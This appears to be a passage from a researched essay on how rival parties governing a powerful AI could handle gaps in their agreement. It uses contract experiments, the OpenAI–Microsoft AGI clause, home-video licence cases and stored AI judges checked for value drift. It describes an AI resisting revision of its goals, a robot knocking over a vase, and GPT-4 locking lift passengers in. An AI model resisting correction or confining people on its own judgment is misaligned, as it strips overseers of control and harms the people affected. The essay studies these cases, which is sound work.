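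The auctions worked much as expected, with the fixed price and the minimum both averaging about 40. But when the cost was low, buyers with flexible contracts paid more than the minimum three times out of four, and paid 51 on average. Even so, sellers often delivered poor quality under flexible contracts and almost never did under rigid ones, although they earned less under the rigid ones. The rigid contract was more profitable for buyers, and many of them chose it.

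The higher price alone removed the advantage of flexibility. At these average prices, if no product had been of poor quality, the buyer would have earned 82 points a round with a rigid contract and about 80 with a flexible one. Each poor product then reduced the buyer's earnings by another 40 points.

In one variation, Fehr and colleagues lowered the highest price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, and sellers delivered poor quality less often. In another, a computer randomly drew the terms from the earlier auction results and randomly assigned the contracts to sellers. The terms were as good as before, but sellers now often delivered poor quality under rigid contracts too. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder conclude that terms guide people's sense of what they deserve only when competition has set them. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation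 Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, the same researchers found that the basic effect remains when people can make informal promises and renegotiate.

T and W can learn only a little from these experiments. They involved 328 students, who earned about 59 Swiss francs each in two hours and never knew whom they were trading with. Governments and companies negotiate through officials and lawyers, and may behave differently. The students also knew every possible cost and its probability, so the experiments included no unforeseen events.

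The variation without competition may be closest to T and W's situation. No rival sellers bid for the right to share an AI with W, and T had to reach terms with the one partner available, so T might resent even rigid terms. But the AI does most of the work, and it needn't feel cheated. T and W could shade only in what the AI still needs from them, such as honest reports of what they want.

The result with the lower maximum price suggests a way to write a gap into the agreement. T and W could limit how far renegotiation may move each side from what it has now, so that neither spends years hoping for an outcome it will never get.

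### Gaps that people fill without negotiating

People often deal with a new situation without negotiating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box. Then someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human mover with an equally simple contract would walk around the vase, since she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract has an implied term about vases even though neither she nor her employer had thought of them.

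The employer relies on this too. He can sign a short contract because he expects the mover, and a court if necessary, to fill the gaps sensibly. The mover is confident that no court would expect her to finish the job if he locked her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an AI will need the same kind of outside help.

The right answer changes with the situation, so they don't propose programming one community's norms into the AI. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients need urgently, the mover should hurry, even if she might break the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, perhaps she should not hurry. The AI would need to be able to find out which norms apply, as a person does.

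Such an AI would help T and W with most everyday gaps. It would help less with gaps about digital minds, because T and W may come from communities whose norms conflict. The mover and her employer can also appeal to a court that neither controls, whereas an AI strong enough to enforce a goal agreement might have no court above it. T and W would then have to set up their own court, perhaps by appointing judges to apply the old terms instead of negotiating new ones.

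### OpenAI, Microsoft and the meaning of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already had to renegotiate an agreement that depended on what AI would become, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft and keep what came later. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under a later agreement, according to a December 2024 report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion.

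A system could easily meet one definition but not the other. It might do most people's jobs but earn little because competitors had equally good systems, or it might earn $100 billion from advertising without being able to do those jobs.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. By then Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. This is much like the hold-up problem, since OpenAI could use the threat of declaring AGI to get better terms from a partner that had already paid.

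In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). In the agreement, Microsoft also supported OpenAI's plan to reorganise as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders.

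In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended their agreement again, and its terms no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention the AGI clause, but describes payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder and The Irish Times (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026) report that the clause is gone.

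| | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is ending transfers beyond what Microsoft needs to sell products |
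| Where OpenAI may sell | Some products only through Microsoft's cloud service | Any cloud service, but usually Microsoft's first |

Each company wanted something from the other. Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. Microsoft, for its part, wanted to stop worrying about the clause. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with its position told The Irish Times.

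The companies first changed who decided whether the term applied, and six months later they stopped using it. Dates and a cap on payments serve the same purpose without anyone having to define AGI. T and W could copy this for some things, such as how long a party keeps a share of the AI's earnings. But a date can't replace a term like "human" when T's whole purpose is to protect what the term refers to.

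The case was also easier than T and W's. Both companies had thought of AGI from the start, even if they couldn't define it well. They were arguing mainly about money and access, which they could trade, and either could go to court. Neither depended on OpenAI's models to enforce the deal.

### How hard it should be to change the terms

AI developers also revise their model specifications. OpenAI has published a series of dated versions, and Anthropic wrote in its constitution of January 2026 that it expects to change the document as its understanding improves. This is sensible for a new technology, but each company is instructing its own models and needs no one else's consent, so these revisions don't show how rivals would revise terms they had agreed on together.

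How easily T and W can revise their terms affects how well each is protected. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the terms contain a mistake that will make each of them lose 30 units unless someone corrects it. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that W will one day be strong enough to force a change that takes 20 units from T and gives them to W. If nobody can ever change the terms, T and W each lose 6 units on average. If the stronger party can change them at will, any mistake gets corrected, but T loses 8 units on average and W gains 8, so T would prefer terms that nobody can change.

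Requiring both parties to consent would protect each from the other's demands, so T would refuse to give up its 20 units. They would also agree to correct a mistake that hurts them both. But if a mistake hurts only T, W can ask for payment to correct it. If they split the benefit equally, T would give W 15 units to avoid losing 30, because of an error that neither intended. Either party could also block the correction of an error that happens to favour it.

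The parties could make all terms expire after, say, 50 years unless both renew them. T could then get out of a one-sided mistake, but W could also get out of every promise it had made to T. If W ran the AI when the 50 years ended, T would be negotiating from the position described in the bottom row of the table about failed talks.

They could also make some terms easier to change than others. A limit on how many units go to research each year could be easy to change, because a bad change would be easy to reverse. A rule that protects T from losing everything should be harder to change, and perhaps any change to it should take effect only after several years. But T and W would have to guess which terms will matter most, and a new option can make a minor term important.

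The AI might also resist revision, since it would achieve less of what it now aims at if someone replaced its goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to renegotiating with a person, who may want payment for giving up the old contract, and suggest designing an AI's first goals with later changes in mind. It may help if the AI is uncertain about its goals and treats people's corrections as evidence of what they want. But with two parties, the AI would also need to know whose correction counts, because if W alone asks it to reconsider what "human" means, T will want it to refuse.

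Mutual consent also doesn't protect anyone who isn't a party. T and W could agree to take back the reserve they had set aside for digital minds, and both would gain. If they want that promise to survive, they need to either give the trustees a vote on changing it or make it impossible to change. If they make it unchangeable, they couldn't enlarge the reserve even if it turned out to be far too small.

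## Storing judges to apply the agreement to new cases

T and W may not want to renegotiate every time the AI finds something new. They could instead appoint judges to apply the old terms to each new case. But human judges die, and T and W can't know how judges appointed centuries later will think.

Forethought's Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing judges who could apply the agreement to new cases. A text preserves only what its writers thought to include, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. If people learn to emulate brains, the founding parties could store whole human minds to answer such questions. Otherwise, they could store an AI system that had talked through many edge cases with them. The system would learn what the agreement was for and keep enough data about the parties to predict what they would have thought.

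When an unclear case arises, the AI starts a fresh copy of the judge, explains the case and follows the ruling. A fresh copy has had no time to change its values. The scheme tries to keep to what the parties agreed, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, which would act on what people would come to want.

Forethought would generally have the judges alone interpret the terms. The AI systems that do the work would predict what the judges would say, and ask them when unsure. If a million systems each had their own idea of "death", those ideas might diverge and the systems could come into conflict. One judge could be a single point of failure, so there might be several, who would settle their differences before anyone acted on a ruling. Distance is also a problem, since a question from the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth.

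### What the judge has to learn first

T and W disagree about whether the AI would kill Ruth, the dying woman, by scanning her brain to emulate it. A judge stored when the agreement was signed has never heard of emulation. Before it can rule, it has to learn what the scan does, what emulations are like, and how the world has changed.

This learning may change what the judge values. Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, rather than held in a separate part of the mind. If the judge's mind is similar, a new fact might change what it cares about. Even if engineers could keep its goals separate from the rest of its mind, the goals would still depend on concepts such as death, which can change as the judge learns.

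Somebody also has to decide what to tell the judge, and in what order. A judge who first spends a week with cheerful emulations may rule differently from one who first watches the scanner destroy a brain, even if both eventually learn the same facts. A surprising ruling may therefore mean that the judge has learned something important, or that it has lost the values it was stored to preserve.

### Three signs of drift

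Forethought describes three signs that a judge's values have drifted, and how to check for each. The examples here are about a judge stored by T.

| Sign of drift | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge contradicts values that it originally stated clearly | It said that the AI must never kill a healthy person for her own good, and now allows exactly that | Less-informed copies of the judge supervise it |
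| A short, accurate summary of its reasoning would convince a less-informed copy that it has broken a rule it never wanted broken | The summary is that it no longer cares whether anyone has a body | Weaker AI systems search for such summaries, and less-informed copies question the judge |
| The ruling depends on something that the judge itself thinks should be irrelevant | It allows the scan only if it meets the emulations before it sees the scanner | Many copies hear the evidence in different orders, then compare their conclusions |

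The copies can also advise on how to brief further copies. A majority vote among copies can remove random errors. Suppose each briefing has a 10% chance of misleading the copy that hears it, independently of the others. A majority of nine copies would then be wrong about once in 1,100 cases. But if every briefing includes the same misleading argument, all nine may make the same mistake.

Asking less-informed copies has a different weakness, which is that they may object only because they know less. A surgeon from 1800 who was told, accurately, that doctors now remove the hearts of people who are still warm might conclude that medicine had lost its morals, because he wouldn't know about heart transplants. Forethought acknowledges that these methods can also suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, which it hopes many founders would want to allow.

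Fresh judges also don't remember earlier rulings. Courts stay consistent partly by following precedent, but each precedent that T and W's judge reads might change its values.

Storing judges also raises an ethical problem. Forethought notes that repeatedly resetting human minds would be seriously wrong in some cases, and that AI systems may also be moral patients, though it might be possible to design some that resetting doesn't harm. The problem also arises under T and W's own clause, because W thinks a person dies when no running mind has her memories and character. If W's judge is an emulated person, then by W's definition the AI kills her when it switches off the last running copy after a ruling. The AI could leave a copy running, but that copy would keep learning and might drift from the original.

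### When both judges are faithful

Suppose T and W each store one judge, an emulated member of their own group. The AI starts nine copies of each and briefs them in different orders. All nine copies of T's judge say that the scan would kill Ruth, and all nine of W's say that refusing it would let her die, so the vote is tied. The less-informed copies find nothing wrong with either ruling, so neither judge shows any sign of drift.

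Both judges have correctly reported what their own side would have said about emulation, and the two sides would have disagreed, so adding more copies of each judge would not break the tie. A judge can say what the parties would have meant only if the parties' views settle the matter.

Stored judges could correct many omissions and bad measures, even ones that nobody foresaw. The AI could prevent a lot of deaths by keeping everyone sedated in padded rooms, but both judges would reject that immediately. They would also stop it from scanning Ruth and leaving her in storage, which neither party wants. In the earlier example of the devout country and the scientific country, judges from both would have objected when the AI began to reduce friendship.

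T and W could avoid ties by training a single AI judge together. But if neither of them mentioned emulation during its training, its answer about Ruth might depend on which other examples they discussed. They could instead keep two judges and add a third to break ties, but whoever chose the third judge might effectively decide the case.

It would be more honest to agree at signing on what happens when the judges split. For example, the AI could do what the affected person asks, which either side might accept in Ruth's case, or toss a coin. The judges could also make a deal, such as giving T resources in return for allowing scans for people who ask for them. But they would then be renegotiating the agreement on behalf of T and W, whose living members might object.

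### Refusing to explore

Some information might always make the less-informed copies think a judge has drifted, or leave the copies divided however the AI briefs them. Forethought says that an institution afraid enough of drift could refuse to go any further. If it had to decide, it would choose something less than ideal but definitely not catastrophic. It could build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from every other system. It could also stop investigating any technology or philosophical idea it didn't need, and stop everyone else from doing so if it had the power. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection might last indefinitely if nobody reflected on them.

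This is no help to Ruth, because neither scanning her nor waiting is safe on both readings.

The AI could have avoided her case by never learning to emulate brains, but then W would have lost the digital minds it most wants to exist. Refusing to explore favours whichever party is happier with the existing options.

The AI would also have to know what to avoid. T and W couldn't have told it to avoid emulation, because they hadn't thought of it. The research that led to emulation might have begun as an attempt to cure Ruth's illness with better brain scans. To be sure of avoiding every new dilemma, the AI would have to give up some cures, even though its instruction is to prevent deaths.

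Forethought doesn't think purely technological progress is very likely to change a judge's values, so fear of such a change is a weak reason to stop that progress altogether. If founders stopped it too soon, their descendants might never be able to leave Earth, where plants and animals will probably die out in one to two billion years.

Stopping philosophy has a different drawback. Forethought considers it possible that all institutions that pursued philosophy far enough would end up behaving in much the same way, perhaps because some form of moral realism is true. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate could keep their different values forever. Refusing would protect them from manipulation, but it would also keep them from hearing good arguments that they were wrong.

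### Film licences and home video

Courts usually can't refuse to consider a new technology when somebody sues over it. American courts had to decide whether licences signed before home video allowed film companies to sell cassettes, and two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions.

In 1969 Herbert Cohen licensed the song "Merry-Go-Round" for the film *Medium Cool*. The film company could record the song "in any manner, medium, form or language" and show the film in cinemas and "by means of television". Cohen kept all other rights. Paramount, which took over the licence, later sold about 2,725 videocassettes of the film for $69,024.

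Writing for the court in *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, Hug (1988) rejected Paramount's argument that showing a cassette at home was equivalent to showing the film by means of television. Broadcasters control what viewers can see and when, but someone with a cassette decides for herself. Both sides accepted that home video recorders were unknown in 1969, so Cohen could not have had cassettes in mind and the film company could not have paid for the right to sell them. Hug added that courts should read licences in line with copyright law's purpose of benefiting authors.

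In 1939 Igor Stravinsky gave Disney a licence to use *The Rite of Spring* in "one motion picture" for $6,000. Disney could record the music "in any manner, medium or form", and Stravinsky, like Cohen, kept whatever he hadn't granted. Disney used the music in *Fantasia*, and the film's 1991 video release brought in more than $360 million. The music publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's copyright, sued over sales outside the United States.

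Leval (1998), in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company*, wrote that it was more reasonable to read "motion picture" as including a film on video than as excluding it. He reasoned that if Stravinsky had wanted to keep new markets for himself, he should have put that in the contract. The court still ordered a trial about a separate condition on showing the film in licensed theatres.

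| | Paramount's licence | Disney's licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words in dispute | "by means of television" | "one motion picture" |
| Court's approach | A use unknown at signing stays with the copyright owner unless the licence is broad enough to cover future methods | Whoever wants an exception to the most reasonable reading must have written it in |
| Who bore the risk of a new use | The film company, which needed a new licence | The copyright owner, who got no share of the new profits |

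The results differed partly because "television" is a narrower term than "motion picture", but the judges also disagreed about principle. Leval criticised Hug's opinion for favouring authors, and held that courts should favour neither side.

Leval also doubted that courts could learn much from the parties' intentions, since they usually had none about a use they weren't thinking of. By then there were no known surviving witnesses to the 1939 negotiations. Stored copies of Stravinsky and Walt Disney might not have helped. If the court had told them about the $360 million, Stravinsky might have said he would never have given that up for $6,000, and Disney might have said he had bought the right to show the film in any form. Both could be sincere, and still be describing the bargains they wished they had made. (Home video wasn't wholly unforeseeable in 1939, since Disney's lawyers had evidence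 of a small market for watching films at home.)

Hug's approach lets the copyright owner hold up the film company. Cohen's lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Movie Artists May Cash In on Videotapes* that studios would have to renegotiate before selling such films. *Video Rights Ruling a Thorn for Hollywood*, in the same paper, reported that around 20,000 films were available on cassette at the time, but that dozens of others, including *Bringing Up Baby*, were not, because of rights disputes or because somebody refused to sign. Leval worried that a rule against film companies would discourage them from trying new technology. He admitted that cutting authors out of unforeseen profits was "not an altogether happy solution".

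A contract can cover uses that nobody has thought of. A 1973 licence for songs in *American Graffiti* let the film company show the film "by any means or methods now or hereafter known", and a court decided that this included cassettes. T and W could likewise agree on who decides about anything unforeseen. Without such a clause, their judges couldn't use Hug's approach. He could leave the cassette rights with Cohen because Cohen owned the song, but neither T nor W had owned the right to decide what happened to Ruth.

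### Giving AI judges rules of interpretation

Judges often rely on general rules for reading laws, such as keeping closely to the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such rules make AI judges agree more often.

In one conversation, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, two passengers wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them, then later let them out because keeping them there was doing more harm than good. It had drawn opposite conclusions from the same laws.

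In their main experiment, He and colleagues turned 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into requirements for a chatbot's answers. Five openly available AI models judged whether answers from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed with one another on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed on more than 85%.

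One dissenting model was enough to count as a failure to agree. If each model independently gave an unusual answer 13% of the time, five models would fail to agree about half the time. So the figure of 20 rules doesn't mean the models were usually closely divided.

He and colleagues then chose the five rules that caused the most disagreement and used 5,000 conversations. They tried twelve ways of interpreting the rules, and had all five models use the same one each time. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance. Many kinds of guidance helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

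T and W could therefore make their judges more consistent by telling them how to interpret the agreement. But narrow and broad readings of a rule can lead to opposite answers, and T and W would want different ones. A narrow reading of "death" might favour T, and a broad one W. Choosing a reading when they sign might settle Ruth's case, but it wouldn't show what T and W would have said about her.

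He and colleagues also tried rewriting five rules to reduce disagreement between the twelve methods' results. One AI model judged answers using each method, and another rewrote the rules. They scored disagreement from 0, when all twelve results are the same, to 1, when they are evenly split. Rewriting lowered the score for a rule about minimising threats to humanity from 0.41 to 0.03. The score for a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty fell from 0.27 to 0.03.

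The new version of the rule about torture says only that answers must not "promote or condone" it. This is easier to apply, since a soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, though it doesn't oppose it either. The new version also requires less. Most of the seven people who checked the final versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent. They used fairly small models, so newer ones might agree more often. They also used ordinary conversations, and nobody yet knows how any model would handle something as unfamiliar as emulation.

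If T and W let an AI rewrite their clause in this way, it might replace "prevent human deaths" with "keep living human bodies alive". The judges would then agree about Ruth, but only because the AI had written T's reading into the clause. W should insist on approving any such change, even if the AI presents it as a clarification.
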